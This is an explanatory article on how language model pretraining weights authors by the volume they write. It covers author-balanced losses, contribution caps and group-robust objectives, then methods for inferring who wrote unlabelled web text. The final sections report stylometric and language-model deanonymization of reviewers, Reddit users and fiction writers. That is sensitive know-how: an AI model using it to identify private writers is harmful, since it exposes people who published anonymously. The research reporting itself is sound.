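# Giving authors equal influence in language model training: caps, author-balanced losses and group-robust objectives

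## How language model training weights authors by the amount they write

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. The large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude acquire most of their command of language, and much of their knowledge of the world, in a first stage of training called pretraining. In this stage, the model learns to predict how each passage continues in an enormous collection of writing, called the corpus. Pretraining usually counts every piece of text equally, regardless of who wrote it, so a person who wrote a thousand times as much as someone else gets roughly a thousand times the weight. Researchers have several ways to change this, but many require knowing who wrote the text, which web pages often don't record.

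### Tokens and the loss

Before training, software called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, chunks that are often a short word or part of a longer one, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for Gopher, DeepMind's model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. A program that can assign a probability to the next token can therefore assign one to any text. Pretraining consists only of training the model to predict the next token.

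Each prediction earns a penalty, the loss, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, and a certain, correct prediction costs nothing. After each batch of text the training software works out the gradient, meaning the direction in which to nudge the parameters so that the average loss falls, and takes a small step that way. If the corpus has N tokens with losses ℓ_1 to ℓ_N, the quantity that training pushes down is

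L = (ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_N) / N

Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, write this token-weighted loss more generally, with a multiplier on each token's loss, and note that standard practice sets every multiplier to 1. A multiplier of 0 drops the token, a fraction reduces its influence, and anything above 1 acts like extra copies. They also give the usual reason for equal weights, which is that with unlimited data they lead the model to the true distribution that the text came from. But that distribution reflects the authors' unequal output, so the argument doesn't show that weighting tokens equally gives authors equal treatment.

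The multipliers can affect a model's performance. Helm and colleagues tested weighting schemes intended to improve the handling of long documents, not to address authorship. Compared with equal weights, one scheme raised Llama-3 8B's score on a set of long-document tasks from 44.4 to 46.5, but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, from 63.4 to 60.2.

### The same loss, added up by author

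Now sort the tokens by who wrote them. Say author a wrote n_a tokens, and the model's average loss on those tokens is L_a. The total becomes

L = Σ_a (n_a / N) · L_a

Only the order of the addition has changed. Each author enters the objective with weight n_a/N, the author's share of all tokens. The gradient splits up in the same way, so the training step is the sum of the steps each author's text would produce alone, each multiplied by that author's share.

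A small invented corpus gives the formula some numbers. It holds 100 million tokens by 1,100 authors, who fall into three tiers.

| Authors | Tokens each | Weight of one author | Weight of the tier | Weight of the tier if every author counted the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000,000 | 5% | 50% | 0.9% |
| 90 | 400,000 | 0.4% | 36% | 8.2% |
| 1,000 | 14,000 | 0.014% | 14% | 90.9% |

Each of the ten most prolific authors counts as much as 357 of the thousand occasional ones. If a change to the parameters raised the loss by 0.1 for every occasional author and lowered it by 0.03 for each of the ten prolific ones, the total loss would fall by 0.001 (0.015 minus 0.014), and training would favour the change.

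The effective number of authors summarizes this kind of concentration in a single figure. It is one divided by the sum of the authors' squared shares, so 1,100 equal authors would give 1,100. In the invented corpus, the squared shares add up to 0.0265, nearly all of it from the top ten authors, and the effective number is about 38. Two tokens picked at random therefore have a 2.6% chance of coming from the same author, as they would in a corpus by 38 people who all wrote the same amount. Ecologists call this formula the inverse Simpson index. It is insensitive to the number of authors who write very little, and would still give about 38 if 14,000 people who wrote 1,000 tokens each replaced the thousand occasional authors.

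### How far this resembles a vote

An author's weight matters most where authors would continue the same passage differently and nothing earlier in the passage distinguishes them. A model then minimizes its loss by predicting an average of their habits. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when every expert supplies an equal part of the data, the ideal model reproduces the plain average of the experts. When the parts are unequal, the average is weighted by how much each expert wrote. Suppose that in the invented corpus the ten prolific authors and one of the ninety write "soda", the other 1,089 write "pop", and everyone mentions fizzy drinks at the same rate per token. The model should give "soda" a probability of 50.4%, although only 1% of the authors use the word.

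The finished model's output depends on its "temperature", a setting that developers can lower to favour likelier tokens. At the lowest setting the model always produces the likeliest token, so it would write "soda" every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that this kind of sampling amounts to a majority vote among the experts. To test the idea, they trained small chess models on records of online games by players below a rating ceiling. At a temperature near zero, the models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 played at around 1500, because individual players' blunders tend to cancel out. A third model, with a ceiling of 1500, did not outplay the players it learned from. Pooling many authors can thus be an advantage, but in ordinary pretraining the majority is counted in tokens, so eleven people out of 1,100 can hold it.

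An author's overall share of the text can understate their influence on a particular subject. *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources*, on Schneier on Security, reports that Cicero wrote 10% of all surviving Latin but 70% of the surviving Roman uses of the word "republic". In a model trained on all surviving Latin, Cicero's weight would be 0.1 in the formula above, but roughly 0.7 where the text mentions the republic.

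Context can also help a minority's habits survive the averaging. If the opening of a passage reveals what sort of person wrote it, the model can continue as that sort of person would. Zhang and colleagues found that their chess model's internal representations captured the identity of the two players, although the model was trained only on moves and results. So an author's weight in the training objective is exactly n_a/N, but this fraction is only a rough guide to their influence on any given answer.

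If training were an election, it would be a strange one, because authors are never asked for their views. Someone with firm views on taxation who writes only about gardening has no influence on what the model learns about taxation, while a novelist who invents a bigoted character adds to the weight of bigoted views. Authors can also gain weight without limit by publishing more, and a state that scripts the news can shift a model's answers by doing so.

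Developers also decide which text to include. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) reports that the training text for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, came from websites that Reddit users had linked to in submissions with at least three upvotes. Developers then adjust the mixture. Rae and colleagues drew 2% of Gopher's training text from Wikipedia, which made up under 0.2% of the tokens they had collected, and 10% from news, which made up 29%. A token from Wikipedia therefore carried about 34 times the weight of a token from a news article. Strictly, n_a and N must therefore count each token as many times as training uses it, which may be zero. Rae and colleagues chose those proportions to get the best performance on tests, without considering fairness to authors. Still, the Gopher mixture is evidence that developers already depart from raw volume when they have a reason to, although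 by source rather than by author. In later training stages, developers tune a chatbot on examples and ratings of good answers. These stages change its behaviour again and do not follow the formula based on n_a and N.

Many people write nothing, so their weight is zero, and they differ from the people who write. Max Planck Society's *Online discussions* describes a four-week field experiment with 520 people in six Reddit communities. Participants who found the discussion toxic, disrespectful or polarised were more likely to stay silent, while the most prolific tended to be male and highly interested in politics. Pew Research Center found that about half of US adults on TikTok had never posted a video. Most human language is conversation that nobody records. Drawing on work by the linguist Jack Grieve and colleagues, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott argues in *What "language" is a language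 model a model of?* that any corpus represents a particular variety of language, whether or not its builders chose one. People who call for more representative data therefore have to specify what the data should represent.

### How unevenly people write online

Wikipedia is one of the most common sources in training corpora, and a tiny fraction of its editors make most of the edits. In *Editorial Trajectories in Wikipedia Reflect Underlying Hyperlink Structure*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed a January 2025 copy of the English edition and found that editors with at least 1,000 edits, about 0.08% of the total, made 61% of the edits. This is only a proxy for how much text they wrote, because some of those accounts are bots and an edit can be anything from a comma to a whole article. In *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues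 (2026) removed the bots they could identify and measured the imbalance with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone contributes equally to 1 when one person does everything. The coefficient for each month's article edits has stayed near 0.8 since 2005, and the share made by the most active 1% has grown.

Authorship is less concentrated on discussion sites. In *Disproportionate Voices*, Kim and Noh (2025) counted 260 million comments posted by 6.2 million users between 2008 and 2020 on Naver News, South Korea's largest news aggregator. The most active 10% of users wrote half of the comments, and the least active 50% wrote 15%. On Community Notes, where X users add context to posts, the top 1% of authors wrote 28% of the notes, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025). The sum of the authors' squared shares was 0.000878, which gives an effective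 number of about 1,140 authors.

Reddit looks even less concentrated. Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) found in *Social Simulacra in the Wild* that, in five communities over two weeks in early 2026, the top 1% of 81,083 authors wrote 13.5% of the posts and comments, and about 63% of authors contributed exactly once. Two weeks of data probably hide some of the concentration that would appear over the years of writing in a training corpus. Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026), who measured activity on X, YouTube and Gab in five-day windows in *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, suggest that such periods may be too short for the most extreme posters to pull away from the rest. A training corpus may also include more and more writing by machines, which can be far more concentrated. On Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents, Goyal and colleagues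 found that the top 1% of accounts wrote 48% of the content.

The invented corpus, where the top 1% of authors hold 50% of the tokens, is thus more concentrated than these human discussion sites but less concentrated than Wikipedia's edit history. All the real figures count edits, notes, posts or comments, while the loss counts tokens, and shares of the two can differ widely. In the web-page portion of *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic websites, a single host supplies 9.3% of the tokens from 0.09% of the documents, and 37 hosts supply half of all tokens. A host can have thousands of authors, so these figures don't measure concentration by author. *Organize the Web* (2025) found that most web domains are small. A 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages behind many training corpora, contained 14.7 million domains with at most a thousand documents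 each and only 18,500 with more.

Weighting authors by how much they write matters mainly when prolific authors write different sorts of things from everyone else, and evidence from comment sections indicates that they do. Kim and Noh ran a classifier over a sample of the Naver comments and found that frequent commenters were significantly more likely to post uncivil or hateful comments. They also found that participation was most unequal under political news and the most widely read stories.

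### Four kinds of remedy

The remedies fall into four kinds, each based on a different idea of what ought to be equal. Removing repeated text treats distinct texts as equals, so a press release that appears on 500 sites should count once, but the ten prolific authors in the invented corpus keep their 50% share if they never repeated themselves. Capping or equalising authors treats writers as equals. A contribution cap limits how much any one person can add, while an author-balanced loss gives every author the same weight by averaging within each author first and then across authors, which would cut the ten authors' share to 0.9%. Protecting the worst-served group aims for equal results. Training concentrates on whichever dialect, region or other group the model currently predicts worst, however many authors it has and however much they wrote. Matching a population also counts people who wrote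 nothing. It trains the model until its answers vary as the answers of a stated public do, so the developer needs survey data as well as a corpus.

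## Deciding whether a predictor should weight authors equally

A developer choosing among these remedies first has to decide what the model is for. A phone keyboard or speech recogniser predicts text, so it should weight authors by their share of the text it will be used on, which gives prolific authors more weight. A chatbot also answers questions and acts for people, so it needs a default answer where authors disagree, and how much each author happened to write is an odd basis for choosing one. Changing the author weights can reverse that default while hardly affecting how well the model predicts text.

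### The corpus as a mixture of authors

Imagine producing the corpus in two steps: draw an author a with probability w_a, then let that author write a document. The weights are the authors' shares of the documents, which equal their shares of the tokens if all documents have the same length. Write p_a(x) for the probability that a document by author a opens with the words x, and p_a(y|x) for the probability that the author then continues with y. Across the whole corpus, a document opens with x with probability Σ_a w_a p_a(x), and opens with x and continues with y with probability Σ_a w_a p_a(x) p_a(y|x). Dividing the second sum by the first gives

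p(y|x) = Σ_a P(a|x) · p_a(y|x), where P(a|x) = w_a p_a(x) / Σ_b w_b p_b(x)

An ideal predictor, with unlimited data and parameters, therefore averages the authors' habits, weighting each author a by P(a|x), the probability that they wrote the prompt x. Bayes' rule gives this probability by updating the weight w_a, which is the prior probability of author a before any text appears.

*SoK* (2023) describes a language model's writing style as a mixture with one component per author or demographic group, and reports a proof that, under certain technical conditions, a long enough prompt can bring out any component. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) applies the idea more literally, drawing each training sequence from a newly invented language without a label identifying it. The model can lower its loss only by inferring the language from the tokens so far, and the ideal prediction becomes more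 certain as the sequence gets longer.

Suppose type A authors are 10% of the people in a corpus but write 90% of the documents, and always answer "yes" to some question. Type B authors are the other 90% of people, write the other 10% of the documents, and always answer "no". Weighting authors by how many documents they write gives type A a prior of 0.9, while weighting them equally gives it 0.1.

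| Prompt | Probability of "no", volume weights | Probability of "no", equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely from both types | 10% | 90% |
| 99 times likelier from type B | 91.7% | 99.9% |
| 99 times likelier from type A | 0.1% | 8.3% |

The model's answer to the ambiguous prompt depends entirely on the weights. If the evidence instead favors type B by 99 to 1, the odds of "no" are 11 to 1 under volume weights and 891 to 1 under equal weights, so the model probably answers "no" either way. Switching from volume to equal weights always multiplies the odds by 81. If one type were 10% more likely than the other to write each word of a prompt, about 46 words would offset that factor. Many questions to a chatbot are shorter than that and reveal little about the writer's habits.

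How well real models fit this picture depends on their stage of training. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same equation, with a speaker's beliefs, goals and emotions in place of the author's name. The paper compares seven open models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, on five collections of conversations. Before tuning, human replies were about as predictable to the models as their own output, as they should be for a good mixture. After tuning, the models' own output was very predictable to them and human replies were much less so. These results are evidence that pretrained models capture the overall spread of human writing, though they don't test whether each author has the weight given by the formula. The paper also warns that a few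 demographic details in a prompt say far too little about the speaker, since people who share those details vary so much.

### What the wrong weights cost an ideal predictor

Suppose the text that a model will meet follows the volume weights w, but its developer trains it with equal weights v. Over a whole document d, the ideal predictor's expected extra loss is

Σ_d p_w(d) · ln[p_w(d) / p_v(d)] ≤ Σ_a w_a · ln(w_a / v_a) = KL(w‖v)

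KL(w‖v) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The inequality holds because the two imaginary ways of producing a corpus differ only in how they draw the author. If every document carried its author's name, the extra loss on name and text together would be exactly KL(w‖v), and hiding the names cannot make the two corpora easier to tell apart.

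In the two-type example, the bound is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or 1.76 nats. (A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms, as we have so far.) This bound is for the entire document. For a document of 1,000 tokens, it averages 0.0018 nats per token, as if the model gave every correct token about 0.2% less probability than it should. For the earlier invented corpus of 1,100 authors, the bound is 2.28 nats if all documents have the same length. Even with 100 million authors, one of whom wrote practically everything, equal weights could add at most 18.4 nats per document. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) proves a more general bound for learners that start from a wrong prior. That bound contains the same divergence, divided by the number of observations.

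If the two types write identically except for the "yes" or "no", all 1.76 nats come from that one token in 1,000. A developer watching the average loss could easily miss a change that turned a 90% "yes" into a 90% "no".

The bound also applies in the other direction. If the model will be used on text from people in equal proportions, weighting authors by volume adds up to 1.76 nats of loss in this example. The best weights are therefore those that match the text in use, which may differ from those of the training corpus. Reducing an author's weight adds little loss for an ideal predictor, but the bound gives no such guarantee for dropping an author completely, because the divergence becomes infinite when v_a is zero for someone who does write.

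### Why real models can pay more

An ideal predictor starts with an accurate model of every author's writing and only has to infer who wrote a given document. A real model must also learn how the authors write. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* separates these two tasks for documents produced by a mixture of N transformers. Identifying which transformer produced a document of T tokens adds at most ln(N)/T to the loss per token, or 0.014 nats for a million transformers and 1,000 tokens. The remaining terms in the bound come from learning the transformers themselves, and they grow with the number of parameters and shrink as documents accumulate. The amount of data therefore limits equal weighting, which makes a model depend more on authors who supplied little text, either by repeating their work or by discarding other people's.

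Model size is another constraint, and its effects can be abrupt. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested what models could recall. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing from 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% of the mix or less, and improved steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, had near-zero accuracy at 30% and reached 80% accuracy at 40%. Longer training barely helped. At a 20% share, the smaller model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none.

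Gu and colleagues explain this as a packing problem. A model with limited capacity lowers its total loss most by using that capacity where each unit reduces loss the most, so a source with a small share may get none. Those models are tiny by current standards, and the critical share falls as models grow, but similar jumps appeared at 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Changing author weights could therefore raise a neglected community's share above the critical level or lower a prolific specialist's share below it.

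The number of facts matters too. When Gu and colleagues trained models on a random subset of the biographies, the models memorised more biographies in total, because each one came up more often. Equal weighting might do the reverse by spreading the training over many occasional writers, each with their own particulars. A small model could then learn little beyond what those writers have in common. This is an inference from the results on biographies, since the experiment did not vary author weights.

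Weighting authors should have a lasting effect on a language model's default answers, though perhaps not on long passages that it has trained on often enough to memorise. Some researchers have doubted whether weights have a lasting effect on large networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the influence of loss weights faded over repeated passes through the training data when a network could classify every training example correctly. A language model can't fit every answer to an ambiguous prompt in this way, because no setting of its parameters gives both "yes" and "no" a probability of 1.

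### Two averages that answer different questions

Medical statisticians face a similar problem because their data often come in clusters of unequal size. *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* (Seaman, Pavlou and Copas, 2014) gives the example of dental data, where patients with fewer teeth tend to have worse teeth. Averaging over teeth therefore gives a healthier result than averaging over patients. Statisticians call cluster size informative when it is related to what the cluster contains.

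In trials that assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment, researchers have to choose between two estimands, the term for precisely defined quantities that a trial sets out to estimate. Say there are M clusters and N participants, and cluster j has n_j participants with an average outcome of Ȳ_j. For each treatment, the outcome can then be summarised as

participant average = Σ_j (n_j / N) · Ȳ_j

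cluster average = Σ_j (1 / M) · Ȳ_j

In language model training, tokens correspond to participants, authors to clusters and losses to outcomes, so the participant average becomes the token-weighted loss and the cluster average becomes the author-balanced loss.

The choice of weighting can change a trial's conclusion. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* (Kahan, Blette and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed RESTORE, which compared a sedation protocol with usual care for 2,449 critically ill children on ventilators, in 31 clusters of 12 to 272 children. The protocol multiplied the odds of one adverse event, noisy breathing after the breathing tube was removed, by 1.65 (p = 0.04) when each child counted equally and by 1.38 (p = 0.17) when each cluster did. At the conventional cut-off of 0.05, the harm is statistically significant only when children count equally. The odds ratio was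 2.26 in the seven clusters with at least 100 children and 1.15 in the rest, but this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.21), so RESTORE doesn't establish that the protocol's effect varied with cluster size.

Either average can be appropriate, depending on the question. *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains that participant averages suit questions about the effect on patients, while cluster averages suit questions about the clusters themselves, such as how a policy changes hospitals' behaviour. A keyboard company has the same choice between measuring errors per word typed and errors per user. *CRT-Estimands Framework* (Kahan, Bretz and colleagues, 2026), a consensus guidance document, asks researchers to state how they weight individuals and clusters, but deliberately does not recommend one weighting. Developers of language models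 could at least routinely state how they weight authors.

The analogy with a hospital trial can mislead because people are the observations in the trial but the clusters in a corpus. Counting people equally therefore means using the participant average in the trial and the cluster average in the corpus.

A compromise between the two averages needs its own justification. A common statistical method, the mixed-effects model, weights a cluster by n_j / (1 + (n_j − 1)ρ), where n_j is the cluster's size and ρ measures how alike its members are. If ρ is 0.05, a cluster of 100 gets about 17 times the weight of a cluster of one. In their work on RESTORE, Kahan and colleagues object that these weights serve statistical efficiency and are hard to interpret, since they depend on the data as well as on the question. An author weighting halfway between equal weight per token and equal weight per person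 is open to the same objection unless its developer can explain its purpose.

All of these weightings give the same average effect if cluster size is unrelated to content. This may not hold for authors, because frequent commenters in the Korean news comments described earlier were more likely to be uncivil.

### From predicting text to answering for people

When a model samples an answer from its mixture at the standard temperature, the result is the same as drawing an author from P(a|x) and continuing as that author would. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, calls a rule that picks one person at random and follows their wishes a random dictatorship. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that this rule gives people no reason to misreport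 their preferences, assuming that a linear formula can represent those preferences. In the equal-weight version, everyone is equally likely to be picked. Token-weighted training makes people who wrote more text more likely to be picked, so people who could gain nothing by misreporting can still gain by publishing more. Near a temperature of zero, the choice is no longer random, and in the two-type example the model always answers as the 10% of people who wrote 90% of the documents would.

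One argument for equality is that such defaults reach many people. A popular model gives its answer to everyone who asks, whereas a person who always answers "yes" influences only a few acquaintances. In two experiments with 2,582 participants, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* found that people who wrote with slanted autocomplete suggestions afterwards expressed attitudes closer to the assistant's. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* suggests that if large numbers of people used one biased model, it could sway a whole population on a policy. That is an extrapolation, and the experimenters introduced the bias deliberately. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) finds a similar pattern without planted bias in Kaggle programming contests, where the choices developers delegated to a model converged on common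 defaults while those they kept for themselves stayed diverse.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) concludes that using a single algorithm for all decisions of one type is less problematic than critics suppose, because the usual objections fail and the better ones aren't decisive. A narrower reply weakens the case for equal weights more, because a model that tells everyone "no" is just as uniform as one that tells everyone "yes". The reach of a model's defaults is therefore a reason to choose them carefully, or to let answers vary as the public's do, but it supports weighting authors equally only with a further premise.

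The further premise is usually that users are people, not tokens, and that people count equally. Social choice theorists come closest to defending it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues for their methods, and Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describes alignment as finding fair principles for including the diversity of values that people hold. But the most cited theorem on the subject, by the economist John Harsanyi, doesn't establish that the weights should be equal. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, he proved that if a system obeys the standard axioms of rational choice and always prefers what everyone prefers, its goals must be a weighted sum of individuals' goals, with the weights left open. Equal weights come from a separate principle, called anonymity, that swapping two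 people's names should not alter the decision. The same paper also questions, on practical, political and foundational grounds, whether adding up preferences is the right aim.

This literature mostly concerns people's judgments of a model's answers, which developers collect after pretraining. Applying it to people who write web pages takes an extra step, and critics can object that writing a page is not voting, since nobody asked the writers for their views. The best reply is that the developer has to weight the text somehow, and weighting it by tokens is open to the same objection. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the equivalent point about training on human feedback, where the loss function combines conflicting judgments into one behaviour, which is a social choice whether or not anyone intended it.

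The objection does suggest pretraining on text in the proportions that best serve prediction, then consulting people to set the defaults. This works only if later training can override the author weights used in pretraining. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses a theory in which a pretrained model holds a repertoire of characters, and tuning shifts the weight towards a helpful assistant without deleting the others. According to a related hypothesis in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), the assistant is assembled from fragments of many speakers and inherits whatever values those fragments contain. If so, author weights could leave traces in a finished chatbot, although neither account shows how large those traces would be. The threshold experiments suggest a firmer limit on later training. It can shift weight among learned habits, but a small model may never have learned what an underweighted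 source contained.

Another objection is that volume can track expertise. A hydrologist probably writes more about aquifers than a passer-by does, and equal weighting would give them equal influence. How much this matters depends on whether the other authors' errors are random or shared. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can outperform all the experts it learned from if each knows one field and guesses at random elsewhere. Suppose one author in 100 knows the answer and the other 99 guess among ten options. With equal weights, the right answer gets a probability of 10.9% and each wrong one 9.9%, so a model sampled at the lowest temperature always gives the right answer. But if the 99 share a misconception, it gets a probability of 99%, and volume weighting corrects it only if the expert wrote more than all the others together. Defenders of equal weighting can reply that a developer who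 wants expertise should weight for it directly, as DeepMind in effect did by favouring Wikipedia in Gopher's training mixture.

The hardest objection to answer seems to be that writers are only part of the population. If one person in ten writes anything, and the writers are the two types from the example, weighting authors equally gives "yes" 10% and weighting by volume gives it 90%. If non-writers are evenly split, 46% of the whole population favours "yes", and equal weighting is slightly closer to the truth. If 80% of non-writers favour "yes", the figure is 73%, and volume weighting is much closer. Equal weighting removes the extra influence of people who write more, but correcting one of two errors can make the total error larger. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) treats alignment as a statistical problem of learning a population's preferences from a sample of people and issues. On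 that view, a web corpus is a flawed sample before anyone weights it, because its authors selected themselves, and reweighting their text cannot show how people who never wrote would have answered.

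## Working out who wrote unlabelled web text

A developer who wants to cap or balance authors must first know which documents have the same author. Names aren't necessary, as long as the documents can be grouped by writer. Some sources record authorship, a page's web address offers a rough substitute, and software can guess the rest from the writing itself. The best guesses are now fairly accurate for people who publish a lot but almost useless for people who publish little, so limiting the heaviest contributors is much easier than giving everyone the same weight.

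### Sources that record their authors

Forums attach a username to every post, code repositories log who made each change, and papers and books usually name their authors. The share of a corpus that these records cover depends on its mix of sources. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected openly licensed and public-domain text from 30 sources and used it to train models with 7 billion parameters. Their training mixture breaks down roughly as follows.

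| Type of text | Share of the mixture | Usual record of authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers and abstracts | 34% | List of authors |
| Forums and chat logs | 20% | Username on each message |
| Code | 13% | Name on each change |
| Wikis | 10% | Edit history of each page |
| General web pages | 9% | Sometimes a byline |
| Books | 4% | Title page |
| Patents, court opinions, parliamentary debates and other text | 10% | Varies |

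Papers, forums, code and books make up about 71% of this mixture, but most corpora contain more general web text. Most of the pretraining text for the open model described in *Olmo 3* (2025) came from Common Crawl, so separate collections of such material supplied less than half.

Ordinary processing also discards author records. Kandpal and colleagues combined each Stack Exchange question with its answers and comments into one document, and did the same with each day's messages in a chat channel. For Wikipedia, they kept only the latest version of each page, which doesn't show who wrote which sentence. A developer who wants author labels has to save them before these steps and decide how to treat documents with several authors.

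Web pages may carry a byline, either in the visible text or in hidden metadata. Kandpal and colleagues extracted authors' names from news sites and from Foodista, a recipe site, but those two sources make up only 0.05% of their mixture. The share of all web pages with a usable byline is unclear. News is probably the best case. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses a public collection of 2.5 million articles with bylines for more than 13,000 authors. Even there, a byline such as "Staff reporter" can cover a whole newsroom, and two journalists with the same name look like one.

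### The website as a stand-in for the author

Every web page has an address, so a developer can label all web text with little effort by treating each site as one author. This works for someone who writes alone on a personal domain, but it fails badly on shared platforms. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) describes a standard research dataset of 681,288 posts by 19,320 people, all from Blogger.com. If Blogger counted as one author, those 19,320 people together would get the same weight as one hobbyist with a personal domain. Counting each blog's subdomain separately would fix this case, but forum users don't have subdomains. In the news collection, labelling by site would group more than 13,000 journalists into hundreds of publications.

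Manually sorting the largest sites into personal sites, publishers and forums would help. Kandpal and colleagues did a similar manual check when they verified the licences of the 1,000 Common Crawl domains with the most openly licensed text, and kept 537. In the Common Crawl sample described earlier, only 18,500 domains had more than a thousand documents, so a small team could cover most of the sites where the mistake matters most.

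### What labelling mistakes do to the weights

Mistakes in author labels have no effect on the token-weighted loss, which ignores authors. They can have an enormous effect on the author-balanced loss. There are two basic kinds: splitting one writer into several names, and merging several writers into one. If a corpus has M authors, splitting one of them into k names multiplies that author's share by

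k · M / (M + k − 1)

and merging k authors into one divides their combined share by

k · (M − k + 1) / M

The table uses the earlier invented corpus of 1,100 authors, in which ten prolific authors wrote 5 million tokens each, 90 wrote 400,000 each and 1,000 occasional authors wrote 14,000 each. It shows what happens when k is 100, with an author-balanced loss and with a contribution cap of 400,000 tokens.

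| Mistake | Share under the author-balanced loss | Share under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| One prolific author split into 100 names | Rises from 0.09% to 8.3% (92-fold) | Rises from 0.74% to 8.5% (12-fold) |
| 100 occasional authors merged into one | Falls from 9.1% to 0.1% (91-fold) | Falls from 2.6% to 0.75% (3.4-fold) |

Either mistake can be worse than leaving the weights alone. One raises the prolific author's share of the weight from 5% in ordinary training to more than 8%, and the other lowers the hundred occasional authors' share below the 1.4% they had. Such mistakes do less harm under a cap than under equal weighting, because a cap still lets large contributors count for more than small ones.

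Treating each website as one author wrongly merges the users of a forum into a single author and splits a freelance journalist who writes for 20 newspapers into 20.

### Grouping text by style

People have fairly stable habits of punctuation, word choice and sentence length, so software can compare texts by style as well as by subject. In *Understanding writing style in social media with a supervised contrastively pre-trained transformer*, Huertas-Tato, Martín and Camacho (2023) trained a model on 4.5 million texts by about 70,000 authors. They trained it to give similar numerical representations to texts by the same person and dissimilar ones to texts by different people. With eight samples from each candidate, the model could pick the right author from up to 1,616 Reddit users at least 80% of the time.

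Unsigned web pages come without the list of candidates and writing samples which that test supplies, and the problem gets harder as the number of authors grows. Suppose a style test mistakes two different people for the same person once in every 1,000 comparisons. In the invented corpus, it would link each author to about one stranger. In a corpus by a million people, it would link each author to about 1,000 strangers, and a developer who merged everyone connected by a chain of links would treat nearly all of them as one author. Avoiding this requires an error rate well below one in a million.

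Clustering software can be set more conservatively, but then it tends to miss small contributors. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) grouped student posts by style without fixing the number of groups in advance, and compared minimum cluster sizes of 100, 150 and 200 posts. A student with fewer than 100 posts could not have had their own cluster, so the clusters could only show which students write alike. That was enough to disguise the students' writing, which was the goal, but it would merge the occasional authors whom equal weighting is supposed to help.

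Identifying an author is much easier with more text per person. Ma and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Bao and Carpuat on Reddit, in which the true author was among the top eight guesses 2% of the time given one comment and 93% of the time given 16. They also cite evidence that signs of authorship don't always carry over between news articles and tweets, so clustering by style would probably treat some people who write in more than one genre as several authors.

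### Asking a language model

A language model may identify a writer without samples to compare, because its training data included their work. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without a list of candidates or web access. To rule out memorised answers, they used private texts and texts published after the models' training data ended. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 55% of 15,136 unpublished reviews from ICML 2020, a machine learning conference.

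Fable 5.2 identified the account behind 31% of 1,258 Reddit comments, and its accuracy rose sharply with how much the account had posted in the same community over a 12-month period. It was right for 2% of comments from accounts with no other posts there, 13% for those with 1 to 50 posts, 33% for 51 to 200, 54% for 201 to 500, and 69% for more than 500. The gap was wider for fiction. Fable 5.2 identified the author of 4% of stories by writers with no profile on the book site Goodreads, and of all 34 stories by writers with more than 10,000 ratings there.

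These figures may not carry over to typical web text, because the Reddit comments were all at least 200 words long and came mostly from technical and academic communities. Accuracy also varied by community, from 79% in one for C++ programmers to 13% in one for anthropology questions. Still, progress has been quick. Zhang and Zhang built a similar tool on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and had it list 20 possible authors for a news article. The list included the right journalist 1.2% of the time without a prepared database of authors and their articles, and 78% of the time with one. Fable 5.2 needed no such database, though the comparison is loose because the two studies used different texts.

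Desai and colleagues think the pattern is mainly due to exposure during training. They asked Fable 5.2 to rate its familiarity with each ICML reviewer from the name alone. It then identified 76% of the reviews by people it had rated most familiar and none of those by people it had rated completely unfamiliar.

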